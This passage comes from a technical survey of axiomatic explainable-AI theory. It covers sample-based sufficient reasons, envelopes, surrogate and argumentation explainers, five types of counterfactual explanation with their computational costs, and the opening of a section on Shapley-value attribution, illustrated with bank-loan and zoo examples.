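| low | yes | yes | refuse | {(bankruptcy, yes)} |

Each applicant has exactly one minimal sample reason, so the explainer must return that one. According to these reasons, a high income guarantees a loan and a past bankruptcy guarantees a refusal. Otto, who is not in the sample, has both. The bank refuses him, so the reason about income is false, but nothing in the sample reveals this.

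### The complete map of conflicts

Amgoud and colleagues list five minimal incompatible sets:

1. Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility.
2. Feasibility, Coherence and Completeness. Completeness requires the explainer to return every sample reason, including those that conflict.
3. Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness. If a true reason is shorter than the whole instance, Strong Completeness also requires the same reason with a superfluous literal added.
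4. Feasibility, Validity, Success, Irreducibility and Monotonicity.
5. Feasibility, Validity, Success, Irreducibility and Counter-Monotonicity.

Mara's case shows why the last two sets fail. Suppose the sample contains only Mara and an applicant who differs from her in having a high income and who got the loan. Mara's only minimal reason is {(income, low)}. Now add an applicant who differs from Mara only in having a guarantor and who also got the loan. Mara's only minimal reason becomes {(income, low), (guarantor, no)}. Monotonicity would require keeping the old reason, but the new applicant also has a low income and got the loan. Counter-Monotonicity would require the new reason to have been a minimal reason before this applicant was added, but the literal about the guarantor was superfluous then.

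With the missing conflict between Completeness and Monotonicity added, the published list matches the five maximal compatible sets, provided that one first adds to any set the axioms that it implies. All five contain Feasibility and Validity:

| Other axioms in the set | An explainer that satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Success, Completeness, Strong Completeness, Counter-Monotonicity | returns all sample reasons |
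| Success, Irreducibility, Strong Irreducibility | returns all minimal sample reasons |
| Success, Coherence, Strong Completeness, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | returns all true reasons |
| Success, Coherence, Strong Irreducibility, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | returns all minimal true reasons |
| Coherence, Irreducibility, Strong Irreducibility, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity | returns nothing |

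A method that answers every question therefore cannot satisfy both Irreducibility and Completeness. If it satisfies Irreducibility, it violates everything else on the list except the weaker version of Irreducibility, and if it satisfies Completeness, it violates Coherence.

The explainers in the third and fourth rows do not use the sample and instead query the model on every input, which sampling was supposed to avoid, so their trade-offs are less attractive than they look. The third row's explainer is the only one that satisfies Feasibility, Validity, Monotonicity and Strong Completeness. By Monotonicity, any reason it returns for a small sample must still be returned when the sample grows to include every instance. By Validity, that reason then has no counterexample, so the explainer returns only true reasons, and Strong Completeness requires it to return all of them.

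The axioms allow this because the question Q includes the whole classifier κ, not just its decisions on the sample. An explainer that really depends only on the decisions in the sample can satisfy neither row:

- *Third row.* Every sample reason is a true reason for some classifier that agrees with the sample. Strong Completeness thus forces the explainer to return all sample reasons, and that violates Coherence.
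- *Fourth row.* Validity and Monotonicity together allow only reasons that no further case could refute. If the sample contains Mara alone, the only such reason is her complete application. It violates Strong Irreducibility, because the bank would refuse her with or without a past bankruptcy.

The map correctly shows which axioms are logically compatible, but it makes the position of a practical sample-based explainer look better than it is.

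### Envelopes

Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up Irreducibility, which means that explanations may contain unnecessary literals. Legislators increasingly grant people a right to an explanation, which is an argument for keeping Success, and Amgoud and colleagues regard Coherence as protection against erroneous explanations.

The construction uses an *envelope*, a set X of partial assignments with three properties. Each member of X is a sample reason for some case in the sample. Each case in the sample contains at least one member of X. If two members fit cases with different decisions, they contradict each other. The sample itself is always an envelope, since two different complete instances contradict each other, so at least one envelope always exists.

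An explainer is a *coherent explainer* if, for every sample D, the reasons it returns for all the cases form an envelope X, and for each case x it returns exactly the members of X that x contains, so L(D, x) = {E ∈ X : E ⊆ x}. According to Theorem 13 of Amgoud and colleagues, an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success and Coherence if and only if it is a coherent explainer.

The "if" half is correct, but the "only if" half is false. Suppose a sample contains three applicants with no past bankruptcy. Anna has a high income and a guarantor, and Ben has a high income and no guarantor. The bank gave both of them the loan but refused the third applicant, Mara. Suppose also that an explainer returns {(income, high)} for Anna and only the complete instance for every other question, including those about Ben and Mara.

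Every applicant gets a reason that is part of their application. Anna's and Ben's reasons both contradict Mara's, because Mara has a low income. The explainer therefore satisfies all three axioms. But it violates the second condition, because {(income, high)} belongs to X and is part of Ben's application, yet the explainer does not return it for Ben. The published proof shows that the reasons form an envelope but does not cover the second condition.

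There are two ways to repair the theorem. One is to weaken the definition so that each case gets at least one, but not necessarily all, of the members of X it contains. The proof then works. The other is to keep the definition and add a fourth axiom, which says that if the explainer returns a reason for one case, it must return the same reason for every other case in the sample that contains that reason and has the same decision. If Anna learns that her high income was enough, Ben must learn the same about his. The second repair seems preferable where applicants might compare their letters, since it rules out treating like cases differently.

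### The trivial and irrefutable explainers

The simplest coherent explainer uses the sample as the envelope, so it returns a copy of the instance, which is useless as an explanation. Amgoud and colleagues call it the trivial explainer. It satisfies six of the ten axioms, failing only the two irreducibility and two completeness axioms.

Their *irrefutable explainer* is more interesting. It keeps a sample reason only if it contradicts every sample reason for every case with a different decision. This gives a single well-defined envelope, which is also what all the largest envelopes have in common. For the bank's sample of four, the shortest irrefutable reasons are:

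| Applicant | Minimal sample reason | Shortest irrefutable reason |
|---|---|---|
| high income, no bankruptcy, no guarantor | {(income, high)} | {(income, high), (bankruptcy, no)} |
| low income, no bankruptcy, guarantor | {(bankruptcy, no), (guarantor, yes)} | the same |
| low income, no bankruptcy, no guarantor | {(income, low), (guarantor, no)} | the same |
| low income, bankruptcy, guarantor | {(bankruptcy, yes)} | {(income, low), (bankruptcy, yes)} |

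In the first row the explainer has corrected a mistake, because a high income guarantees a loan only for people without a past bankruptcy. In the last row it has made the explanation worse. A past bankruptcy is a true reason for refusal on its own, but the explainer discards it because it doesn't contradict the false reason {(income, high)}. The applicant might conclude that a higher income would have helped.

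An irrefutable reason can still be false, because "irrefutable" means only that no sample reason conflicts with it. If the sample contains just Mara and the applicant with the high income who got the loan, {(income, low)} is an irrefutable reason for refusing Mara. This reason is false because she would have got the loan with a guarantor, even on a low income.

The explainer is at least fast. To test whether a sample reason E for x is refutable, it takes each case x′ with a different decision and deletes every literal that contradicts E. This leaves the largest part of x′ that is consistent with E. If that part is a sample reason for x′, then E is refutable. If it is not, no smaller part of it can be one either, because a smaller part fits at least as many cases. The test needs at most m such checks, each of about mn steps.

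On the zoo data, irrefutable reasons can be very long. Amgoud and colleagues found one with 14 literals, out of 16 features, for classifying the antelope as a mammal, which is barely better than the trivial explainer. Besides giving milk, the reason includes having hair, four legs and a tail, not flying, not being venomous, and so on. Removing any of the 14 literals would make it refutable.

### Explaining a substitute model

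The other practical option is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that agrees with the original on every case in the sample. The explainer returns the surrogate's true reasons, which it can find quickly if the surrogate comes from a suitable family, such as decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and reaches a decision at the end of each branch, and there is always a tree that agrees with the sample. The reasons are coherent because they are all true of a single classifier, and two true reasons for different decisions can't fit the same input.

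For the zoo data, Amgoud and colleagues built a tree with ID3, an algorithm that picks the most informative feature at each step. The tree tests milk first. The antelope's only minimal reason is then {(milk, yes)}, with one literal instead of 14, and the crow's is {(milk, no), (feathers, yes)}. These reasons contradict each other, as Coherence requires.

But the surrogate classifies a feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal without anyone querying the original model on that case. A tree that split on feathers first would have classified it as a bird. The antelope's reason would then have to include the literal (feathers, no), and the crow's would be {(feathers, yes)}.

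In the bank's sample of four, the choice of first question determines whether all of a tree's reasons are true. Income and bankruptcy are equally informative first questions, since each separates one applicant from the other three, and both resulting trees agree with all four decisions. The tree that starts with bankruptcy and splits further where necessary is the bank's actual rule, so all its reasons are true. The tree that starts with income lends to everyone with a high income, which produces the false reason {(income, high)}.

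Amgoud and colleagues also prove a converse, that every envelope has a surrogate, a list of at most m rules, that agrees with the original model on the sample and for which every member of the envelope is a true reason. Coherence therefore guarantees that an explainer's explanations are all true of some possible model, but that model may not be the one that made the decisions. In 2024, it was still an open problem how to recover as many true reasons as possible while keeping Coherence and a reasonable running time. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues have since revisited the coherence and monotonicity of sample-based reasons in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (2026).

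### Leaving some decisions unexplained

An explainer can also keep reasons short and consistent by giving up Success, as most of Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier's explainers do. These explainers treat each minimal sample reason, together with the class it supports, as an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes but their reasons don't contradict each other. A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that contains no attacks and attacks every argument outside it, so it is one way of resolving all the conflicts. The explainer selects some of the stable extensions and returns only reasons that belong to every selected one. Any two returned reasons therefore belong to a common extension, so Coherence holds.

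The number of unexplained decisions depends on which stable extensions are selected. On five datasets, selecting all of them, which leaves only the arguments that nothing attacks, explained no instances. Selecting the largest extensions (by number of arguments) explained between 40% and 60% of instances. When the extensions covering the most instances were selected, the share explained ranged from 14% on a census dataset about income to 96% on one about reoffending. Leaving an applicant's refusal unexplained is hard to reconcile with a legal right to a reason.

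Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier also measured how common the conflicts are. They generated every possible input for the same five datasets, drew samples of different sizes, and counted the minimal sample reasons that no other reason attacked. When the sample contained a quarter of all inputs, at most 0.02% of the reasons were unattacked. With half of the inputs, the share was 0.04% to 3.48%, and even with 94% of them it was only 39% to 67%.

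Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier present these figures as the proportion of correct explanations, but an explanation can be free of attack and false, like Mara's {(income, low)} in the sample of two, or under attack and true, like {(bankruptcy, yes)} in the bank's sample of four. An attack does prove that at least one of the two reasons involved is false, so the figures still count against explainers that return all minimal sample reasons, but they don't measure how many of those reasons are wrong. The experiment also counts every combination of feature values as a possible input, although, as they acknowledge, real inputs may occupy only a small part of that space.

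### When the explainer can use every possible input

The conflict between milk and feathers matters only if an animal could have both. Cooper and Amgoud build this into their axioms by adding *constraints*, which rule out some combinations of feature values as impossible. Their version of Coherence requires only that no *possible* instance contains reasons for two different decisions. If a constraint rules out feathered animals that give milk, the antelope's reason and the crow's no longer conflict. But the constraint has to be correct. Cooper and Amgoud mention a mouse that counts as a mammal because it milks its young and an eagle that counts as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. A constraint that no animal does both would be wrong, because the platypus milks its young and lays eggs.

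They propose seven properties. Success, Non-Triviality, Irreducibility and Coherence are familiar, except that they now refer to all possible instances. The other three concern constraints:

- Consistency: no reason violates a constraint.
- Independence: if one reason for a decision implies another, the second also implies the first.
- Non-Equivalence: no two reasons for a decision fit exactly the same possible instances.

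To see what Independence is for, suppose a classifier outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, under the constraint that only women can be pregnant. A pregnant woman then has two minimal reasons, being a woman and being pregnant. The second is redundant because the first already covers everyone who is pregnant.

The number of such redundant reasons can be very large. Suppose a model outputs the value of its tenth feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least five of the other nine are 1. For an instance with all ten features equal to 1, any five of the first nine form a minimal reason. That makes 126 reasons in addition to the obvious one, the tenth feature itself.

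All seven properties are compatible, provided the classifier uses more than one class. Cooper and Amgoud prove this with an explainer that starts with all the partial assignments that guarantee the decision on every possible instance. It discards any that covers strictly fewer possible instances than another, so in the last example only the tenth feature remains. Of the rest, it keeps the minimal ones, but only one from each group that covers the same possible instances.

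The new explainer satisfies properties named Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility, but this does not contradict the incompatibility of those four axioms, because its Irreducibility property is different. Irreducibility for samples requires a counterexample in the sample whenever a literal is removed from a reason. The new explainer's version allows the counterexample to be any possible instance. This corresponds to Strong Irreducibility, which is compatible with the other three axioms.

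Testing whether a sufficient reason survives the comparison of coverage is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than co-NP, because the test must rule out every better reason, and checking each of those requires its own search for exceptions. To reduce the running time, Cooper and Amgoud also define a version that uses only a sample. It finds a reason in about m²n² steps and keeps all of the seven properties except Coherence.

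## How many kinds of counterfactual explanation do the axioms allow?

The minimal and sample reasons of the last two sections explain why a model made a decision. Someone who wanted a different decision may care more about counterfactuals, which explain why the model didn't make that one. Amgoud and Cooper set out nine axioms for counterfactual explainers and use them to distinguish five types. Two are *necessary reasons*, facts about the instance whose absence would have changed the decision. The other three are *sufficient reasons*, facts that are not all true of the instance and whose presence would have changed the decision. These reasons are sufficient to avoid the decision, whereas the sufficient reasons in earlier sections guarantee it.

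### The nine axioms

Amgoud and Cooper's running example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It has nine instances:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | x₁: beach | x₆: beach | x₇: beach |
| Mild | x₂: mountain | x₈: cinema | x₉: cinema |
| Freezing | x₅: cinema | x₃: cinema | x₄: mountain |

We write {hot} for {(temperature, hot)}, and similarly for the other literals. The axioms use two operations. Writing E into x, denoted x↓E, replaces the values in x with those in E, so writing {hot} into x₃ gives x₆. The set x ⊖ E contains every instance y that differs from x in exactly the literals of E, that is, x∖y = E. For example, x₃ ⊖ {freezing} contains x₆ and x₈, which also describe someone who likes reading but have the other two temperatures.

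| Axiom | Requirement for every explanation E of x | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one explanation exists. | L(Q) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-Triviality | E is not empty. | E ≠ ∅ |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations. | κ(x) = κ(x′) ⇒ L(Q) = L(Q′) |
| Feasibility | E is part of x. | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | E contains only core literals of x's class. | E ⊆ Core(κ(x)) |
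| Sceptical Validity | Changing exactly the literals in E changes the decision, whatever the new values are. | ∀y ∈ x ⊖ E: κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |
| Novelty | E shares no literal with x. | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong Validity | Every instance that contains E gets a different decision than x. | ∀y ⊇ E: κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |
| Weak Validity | Writing E into x changes the decision. | κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x) |

Amgoud and Cooper list six implications. Coreness implies Feasibility, and Strong Validity implies Weak Validity. Sceptical Validity and Weak Validity each imply Non-Triviality. Coreness and Novelty each imply Sceptical Validity when combined with Non-Triviality.

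The list omits a seventh implication, that Weak Validity alone implies Sceptical Validity. If writing E into x changes the decision, E must contain a literal that x lacks. Then no instance can differ from x in exactly the literals of E, so x ⊖ E is empty and Sceptical Validity holds vacuously.

### Seven conflicts

No explainer can satisfy all the axioms in any of these sets:

1. Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
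2. Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
3. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
4. Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
5. Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
6. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
7. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

The fourth and fifth sets fail for every classifier and instance, because a non-empty explanation can't both be part of x and share nothing with x, and because writing part of x into x leaves x unchanged. The other five sets fail only for some classifiers, so each proof needs an example.

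For Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, the example is x₃, the friend who likes reading on a freezing day and goes to the cinema. By Feasibility, an explanation must be one of the four parts of x₃, and each of them violates Sceptical Validity:

- The empty set changes nothing, so the decision is still cinema.
- {freezing} fails because on a mild day the friend would still go to the cinema (x₈).
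- {reading} fails because a climber would also go to the cinema in freezing weather (x₅).
- {freezing, reading} fails because a skier on a mild day goes to the cinema too (x₉).

The explainer therefore has nothing to return for x₃, which violates Success.

The bank example shows a conflict between Success, Novelty and Strong Validity that does not appear in the nine instances. Otto has a high income, a past bankruptcy and a guarantor, and the bank refused him. By Novelty, an explanation for Otto can contain only the opposite literals: a low income, no bankruptcy and no guarantor. These three literals describe Mara, whom the bank also refused. Strong Validity requires an explanation to guarantee a loan, but any explanation made from these literals also describes Mara, so the explainer again has nothing to return.

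The example of Mara and Otto also proves that Equivalence conflicts with Novelty. The two applicants must receive the same explanations, but every possible literal belongs to one of them, so only the empty explanation shares nothing with either. Their example showed earlier that Equivalence conflicts with Feasibility. The new example shows this too, because x₂ and x₄ both lead to the mountain and have no literal in common.

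The first, fourth and fifth sets each include or imply all three axioms in the second set (Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity), so their conflicts follow from the second. This leaves four separate conflicts among the seven sets.

### The five types

In the table below, an instance such as x₂ stands for the explanation that contains both its literals, here {mild, climbing}.

| Type | Definition | Axioms | For x₁ (beach) | For x₃ (cinema) |
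|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | A non-empty set that every instance with x's decision contains | Coreness, Non-Triviality | {hot} | none |
| Sceptical necessary | A part of x such that changing exactly its literals always changes the decision | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | {hot}, x₁ | none |
| Global sufficient | A set that no instance with x's decision contains | Strong Validity | {mild}, {freezing}, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₈, x₉ | {hot}, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₆, x₇ |
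| Sceptical sufficient | A global sufficient reason that shares no literal with x | Novelty, Strong Validity | {mild}, {freezing}, x₃, x₄, x₈, x₉ | {hot}, x₁, x₂, x₇ |
| Credulous sufficient | y∖x for some instance y with a different decision | Novelty, Weak Validity | {mild}, {freezing}, x₃, x₄, x₈, x₉ | {hot}, {skiing}, x₁, x₂, x₇ |

For each type, Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies the listed axioms if and only if it returns only reasons of that type. The proofs are short because the axioms nearly restate the definitions. The credulous case is the least direct. Suppose E satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity, and let y be the result of writing E into x. Then y gets a different decision, and y∖x is E. Conversely, if an instance y gets a different decision from x, then y∖x shares no literal with x, and writing it into x gives y.

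A sceptical sufficient reason has to lead to a different outcome whatever the other features are, even those that the person would never change. For x₃, {hot} is a sceptical reason because nobody goes to the cinema on a hot day. The reason {skiing} is only credulous. A friend who liked skiing would have gone to the mountain on this freezing day, but skiers go to the cinema when it is mild. Mara's two short counterfactuals, a high income and a guarantor, are also only credulous, because neither would help an applicant with a past bankruptcy.

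Less intuitively, adding a literal to a sceptical necessary reason can stop it from being one. For x₂, the climber on a mild day, {mild} and {climbing} are both sceptical necessary reasons. But {mild, climbing} is not, because changing both literals could produce a skier on a freezing day, who also goes to the mountain.

Three of the types do not always exist. Neither kind of necessary reason exists for x₃, and neither Mara nor Otto has a sceptical sufficient reason. Global and credulous sufficient reasons always exist, because every classifier here uses at least two classes. If y is any instance with a different decision, y is a global sufficient reason and y∖x is a credulous one. An instance therefore has exactly one credulous reason for each instance with a different decision, which gives six for x₁ and five for x₃. Amgoud and Cooper's closing statement that sufficient reasons are guaranteed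 to exist is true of the global and credulous types but not of the sceptical one.

### Are there only five?

Amgoud and Cooper name and characterise five types, but they do not prove that the axioms allow no others. Seven of the nine axioms judge explanations one at a time, and combining those seven in every possible way gives 16 different restrictions. Some of these are useless, such as the one that allows only the empty explanation. But Weak Validity alone defines a sixth type, whose explanations do change the decision. For Mara, it allows {(income, high), (guarantor, no)}. This is not a credulous reason, because Mara already has no guarantor, and it is not a global sufficient reason, because an applicant with a past bankruptcy would still be refused. Omitting this type loses little, because its members are just credulous reasons with facts about the person added.

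A more important omission is the contrastive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a minimal set of the instance's literals for which *some* change of values changes the decision. The friend in x₃ has two, {freezing} and {reading}, because they would have gone to the beach if the day had been hot and to the mountain if they had loved skiing. This is a credulous version of a necessary reason, and none of the nine axioms expresses it. Amgoud and Cooper reject such reasons as "of no use to a human user" when features have more than two values, because they don't show which change would work.

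That judgment seems too harsh, because contrastive explanations always exist and at least show a person which features to look at. They also determine the answers to the "why" question, since Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets of literals that guarantee a decision are exactly the minimal sets that share a literal with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. For x₃, such a set must contain both freezing and reading, so only the whole instance guarantees the cinema.

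### When a tick means nothing

The next table shows which axioms hold for the explainer that returns all reasons of each type.

| Axiom | Global necessary | Sceptical necessary | Global sufficient | Sceptical sufficient | Credulous sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Non-Triviality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equivalence | yes | no | yes | no | no |
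| Feasibility | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Coreness | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sceptical Validity | yes | yes | vacuously | vacuously | vacuously |
| Novelty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strong Validity | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weak Validity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Amgoud and Cooper's table has a tick for Sceptical Validity under all five types, and they describe this axiom as guaranteeing a change of decision. For the three types of sufficient reason, the tick does not show that the decision changes. Every sufficient reason contains a literal that x lacks, so x ⊖ E is empty and the axiom holds trivially.

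A false counterfactual can satisfy Sceptical Validity. Suppose an explainer tells the friend in x₃ that a mild day would have changed the decision. This is false, because x₈ also leads to the cinema. But {mild} still satisfies the axiom because it is not part of x₃. Sceptical Validity excludes such errors only for explainers that also satisfy Feasibility. For other explainers, Weak Validity and Strong Validity exclude them.

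### Why closest-input methods form one family

Most counterfactual methods look for the input closest to x that gets a different decision and report what would have to change. They differ mainly in how they measure closeness. Amgoud and Cooper use a theorem about rankings to place them in a single family.

For each question, a *faithful ranking* orders all partial assignments so that every credulous reason is strictly above every partial assignment that is not a credulous reason. Ties are allowed, and some pairs may be incomparable. An explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity if and only if, for some faithful ranking, it always returns exactly the partial assignments that no other partial assignment outranks.

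One direction of the proof starts from a faithful ranking. There are finitely many partial assignments, so at least one is ranked highest. At least one credulous reason exists, and it outranks everything that is not credulous, so every top-ranked assignment is credulous. The other direction starts from any explainer that satisfies the three axioms. We construct a ranking with the reasons the explainer returns on the top level, all other credulous reasons on the second, and everything else at the bottom. This ranking is faithful, and its top level is what the explainer returns.

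The second half of the proof also shows that the theorem requires little of the ranking, which can be built after the fact from whatever the explainer chose. The rankings for two similar people need not resemble each other. A method that always picked the *furthest* input with a different decision would also belong to the family. For x₃ it could return {mild, climbing}, although changing the temperature alone would be enough to change the decision.

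Amgoud and Cooper then identify the ranking behind each common kind of method:

- *Smallest set of features.* The method returns a counterfactual if no proper subset of the changed features could also change the decision. For x₃ this gives {hot} and {skiing}, though the paper lists only {hot}.
- *Fewest changes.* The method counts the changed literals. In this example the results are the same.
- *Smallest distance.* The method uses a numerical measure. If mild is closer to hot than freezing is, it returns only {mild} for x₁, whereas the first two methods return {mild} and {freezing}.

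For the theorem to be correct, the definition of the distance method needs the added condition that E shares no literal with x. Without it, the method also allows {hot, reading} for x₃, because writing this set into x₃ gives the same instance as writing in {hot}. The friend already likes reading, so this answer violates Novelty and is not a credulous reason. A variant that accepts every counterfactual within a fixed distance needs the same condition. It can also violate Success, because there may be no counterfactual within that distance.

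The necessity explainers for classes that Amgoud and Ben-Naim defined are among the few methods outside the family. Membership is little evidence of quality, however. *Joint distribution-informed shapely values for sparse counterfactual explanations* (2026) tested a way of trimming counterfactuals from five existing generators, using four datasets and twelve models. The trimmed counterfactuals achieved the same effects with only 26–45% of the original feature changes, so the generators had often proposed far more changes than necessary.

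Choosing the closest counterfactual often leaves a tie. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, define counterfactuals as differences between two cases in a sample and found, on 12 datasets, that a case had on average between two and six equally close counterfactuals. To break the tie, they count how many nearby cases each candidate could also be a counterfactual for. This usually left a single counterfactual for more than 80% of cases.

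Working from a sample is less of a problem here than it was for the reasons in the previous section. A new case can refute a sample reason, but a credulous reason depends only on one particular input getting a different decision, and the sample contains that input. Lim and colleagues prove that enlarging the sample never removes a counterfactual and can only reveal a closer one.

### The cost of computing them

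Amgoud and Cooper analyse the tasks of checking a proposed reason and finding one. They assume the model is a known logical formula with n yes/no features. In the table, "one evaluation" means running the model on a single input.

| Type | Check a proposed reason | Find a reason, or show that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Sceptical necessary | one evaluation | NP-hard |
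| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | one evaluation |
| Credulous sufficient | one evaluation | NP-hard |

The co-NP-complete checks require showing that no input is an exception. Checking a credulous reason only requires substituting its values into x and running the model once. The same is true of a sceptical necessary reason when each feature has only two possible values, but with more values this check also becomes co-NP-complete.

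Finding a sceptical sufficient reason is easy when each feature has two values, because we only need to flip every feature of x and run the model once. If some set of new literals guarantees a different decision, the complete opposite of x contains that set and must get a different decision too. Mara's opposite is Otto, whom the bank also refused, so Mara has no such reason. When this method does find a reason, it is the longest and least helpful one possible, that everything about the person should have been different. With more than two values per feature, x has no single opposite, and the task becomes NP-hard.

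"NP-hard" means at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true. Programs called SAT solvers often solve this problem quickly in practice, and an explanation of any of the five types can be found with at most n calls to one. Finding global and credulous sufficient reasons is also no longer hard if we already know one input with a different decision, as anyone with the training data usually does. Finding the closest such input remains hard. For both the fewest-changes and smallest-distance methods, even checking an answer is co-NP-complete.

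One evaluation is not enough to check an answer from the smallest-set-of-features method, although Amgoud and Cooper state that it is. It shows that the decision changes, but it doesn't show that no smaller set of features would change it. Their hardness proof for the fewest-changes method also applies here. The proposed counterfactual in that proof changes every feature, so any alternative changes a proper subset of them. This check is therefore also co-NP-complete.

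Contrastive explanations are much easier to compute for some kinds of model. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all contrastive explanations for a decision tree with yes/no features can be computed in polynomial time. Each branch that ends in a different decision from the instance's yields a candidate, which is the set of the instance's feature values that conflict with that branch. The minimal candidates are the contrastive explanations.

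### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to fit human preferences better than sufficient ones. A necessary reason covers many possible changes. For x₁, the necessary reason {hot} means that any other temperature would have changed the decision, whereas sufficient reasons must list mild and freezing separately. Necessary reasons are therefore fewer, and global necessary reasons are also shorter.

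Amgoud and Cooper contrast the one global necessary reason for x₁ with its eight global sufficient reasons. The difference is smaller if we count only minimal reasons, because six of the eight sufficient reasons just add an activity to {mild} or {freezing}. That leaves one necessary reason and two sufficient ones.

The psychological evidence is also indirect. Amgoud and Cooper rely on general findings that people prefer short explanations, citing sources that include Byrne's (2019) survey of research on human reasoning, *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They did not test the five types on people, and earlier studies are unlikely to have compared them, since Amgoud and Cooper present three of the types as new. They also cite Byrne for the finding that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to achieve a better outcome. This favours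 sufficient reasons, which name the new values. Someone who wants to go to the mountain learns little from {hot} because it leaves out the new temperature, and a climber would go there on a mild day but to the cinema on a freezing one.

The more serious problem is how often necessary reasons are missing. In the example, global ones exist for three of the nine instances and sceptical ones for seven. Amgoud and Cooper reply that credulous reasons can also run out if we exclude changes that a person can't make, such as a different age. That is true, but necessary reasons can be missing even without such an extra requirement.

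If every feature has two values, sceptical necessary reasons always exist and describe the same changes as credulous reasons, but they name the old values instead of the new ones. They are rare when features are numerical. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of an applicant who earns $20,000. If the bank requires $35,000, her income is not a sceptical necessary reason for the refusal, because the bank would also have refused her at $21,000. The type of reason that is supposed to suit people best therefore gives no explanation in this ordinary case.

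Part of the problem is that a literal can name only one value. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, allow a literal to name a set of values. In their medical example, a classifier classifies an overweight patient with blood type A as susceptible to a disease. Changing both weight and blood type can reverse the decision, but only for some of the six possible combinations. If the reason is instead "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB", every way of making it false reverses the decision.

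The same idea gives x₃ the necessary reasons it lacked. One is that the day was mild or freezing, since on a hot day the friend would have gone to the beach. Another is that the friend likes climbing or reading, since a skier would have gone to the mountain. The applicant's reason becomes an income below $35,000, which is short and useful. Amgoud and Cooper's framework excludes all these answers before any axiom applies, because it defines an explanation as a set of single-value literals.

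## Why is the Shapley value the only attribution that meets its axioms?

Attribution methods measure how much each feature contributes to a decision, whereas reasons and counterfactuals only identify which features matter. The best-known argument for one particular set of attribution numbers is Shapley's uniqueness theorem, whose proof doesn't involve models.

### Games and shares

A *cooperative game* has a set N of n players and a function v that gives every *coalition*, or subset of players, a number called its worth. The empty coalition has worth 0. In attribution, the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are treated as present, minus the baseline output. A *sharing rule* φ gives each player i a share φᵢ(v).

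Take the model f = 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃, the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). If absent features have the value 0, the game is:

| Coalitions | Worth |
|---|---|
| ∅, {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | 0 |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8 |

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses a three-player game to show how a plausible rule for dividing the total can go wrong. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, players 2 and 3 are worth 7, and all three are worth 8. Suppose each player gets the average worth of the coalitions that contain that player. The shares are then 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25, almost twice the 8 available. Player 1 gets 4.25 despite adding exactly 1 to every coalition, and would get even more if player 2 became more productive.

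### Four axioms and one formula

The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S without i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the worth that i adds by joining. The standard axioms are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the worth of the full coalition. | Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Two players who would add the same to every coalition without them get the same share. | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} ⇒ φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
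| Dummy | A player who never adds anything gets 0. | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for all S ⇒ φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | The shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. | φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w) |

Shapley's own list had three axioms because one of them combined efficiency with dummy. The only rule that satisfies all four is the Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

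The formula is easier to understand as an average over orders. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets the worth they add on joining. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the example, the six orders give:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
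| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 |

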